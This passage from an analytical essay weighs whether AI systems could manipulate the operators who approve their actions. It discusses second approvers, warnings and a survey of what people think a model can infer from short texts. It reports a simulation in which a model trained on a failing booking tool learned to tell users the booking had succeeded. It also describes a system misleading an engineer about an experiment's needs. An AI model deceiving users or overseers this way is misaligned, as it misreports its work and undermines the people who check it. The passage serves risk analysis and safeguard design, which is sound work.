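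Deception can work without a profile too. In another of their simulations, Williams and colleagues trained a model to help people book tickets, with a booking tool that always failed. Simulated users disliked hearing about errors, and the model learned to tell them that the booking had gone through. This worked on users whatever their character, because none of them could see what the tool had done.

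An operator may have similar blind spots. If an engineer can't tell how long an experiment needs to run, a system could mislead her about it without knowing whether she is anxious. An independent record of costs and results would help her, but disguising her writing style would not.

This argument gives good reason to take manipulation seriously, but it doesn't support the claim that an AI could learn who people are from a few lines, because a threat depends less on reading the individual to the extent that it relies on blind spots people share.

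### Second approvers and warnings

Yudkowsky's rules exclude one common safeguard by giving a single gatekeeper the whole decision. He lists committees among the variants that others might try.

If the engineer's request needed two people's approval, and each would independently approve it 20% of the time, it would pass 4% of the time. Real approvals are rarely independent. If the second person copied the first person's decision half the time (again an assumed figure), the request would pass 12% of the time, which is still lower than 20% but three times the rate for independent approvals.

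A second approver also makes tailoring harder if both people read the same message, because reassurance that suits one may irritate the other. And a system can't tailor a message to an approver it knows nothing about. Williams and colleagues make a similar point about the paid raters whose judgements companies use to train models. The model usually has no information about the rater, so it can learn only tricks that work on raters in general. Raters who chat with the model are an exception, because their messages reveal something about them. An approver who reads proposals but never talks to the system would be harder to target, but a false figure that nobody checks could mislead them just as easily.

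Warnings give some protection. In experiments, people resisted a chatbot better after a short warning or after learning that it was meant to persuade them. But Yudkowsky's gatekeepers had about as much warning as anyone could have, with money at stake, and both still gave in. The content of a warning also matters, because operators can check why a system is requesting approval, but they can avoid revealing themselves only if they can tell what a message reveals.

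### What people think a text reveals

People are poor at judging what a language model could infer from a short text, according to a survey of 240 American adults in *Beyond PII* (Wang, Taft and colleagues, 2025). Each participant read four short comments by invented people and rated how likely a model was to infer each of eight attributes, such as age, income or job. The researchers chose comments that each allowed only one of the eight inferences.

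Participants recognised the right attribute 48% of the time. Choosing at random among the five ratings would have given 40%, because two of the five counted as "likely". Participants did best on location and relationship status, at over 60%, and worst on occupation, at 21%. 8% recognised all four attributes, and 14% recognised none. People who used chatbots every day did no better than those who rarely did.

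Participants also suspected inferences that the comments didn't allow. A second score gave half the marks for spotting the right attribute and half for ruling out the other seven. Participants averaged 0.58, which Wang and colleagues compare with 0.40 for random answers. A stricter baseline is answering "unlikely" every time, which would have scored 0.50. People therefore misjudge the risk in both directions. The engineer might worry about a harmless remark on the weather and overlook a phrase that reveals her job.

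The researchers then named the attribute and asked participants to rewrite the comment so that a model could no longer infer it. Only 28% of the rewrites worked. One comment began "MBA felt right" and later mentioned career benefits. One participant hid the writer's qualification by changing "MBA" to "Getting my degree", while another removed the words about careers but left "MBA" in place.

Rewording a sentence was the most common tactic, and it failed more often than it worked. Making the text vaguer or more general worked better. The study may understate what people can do for themselves, since participants had no personal stake in the privacy of an invented taxi driver. But an operator would first have to notice the problem, without being told which attribute the text revealed. ChatGPT's rewrites worked 50% of the time, though an operator who used it would have to show the original message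 to another AI.
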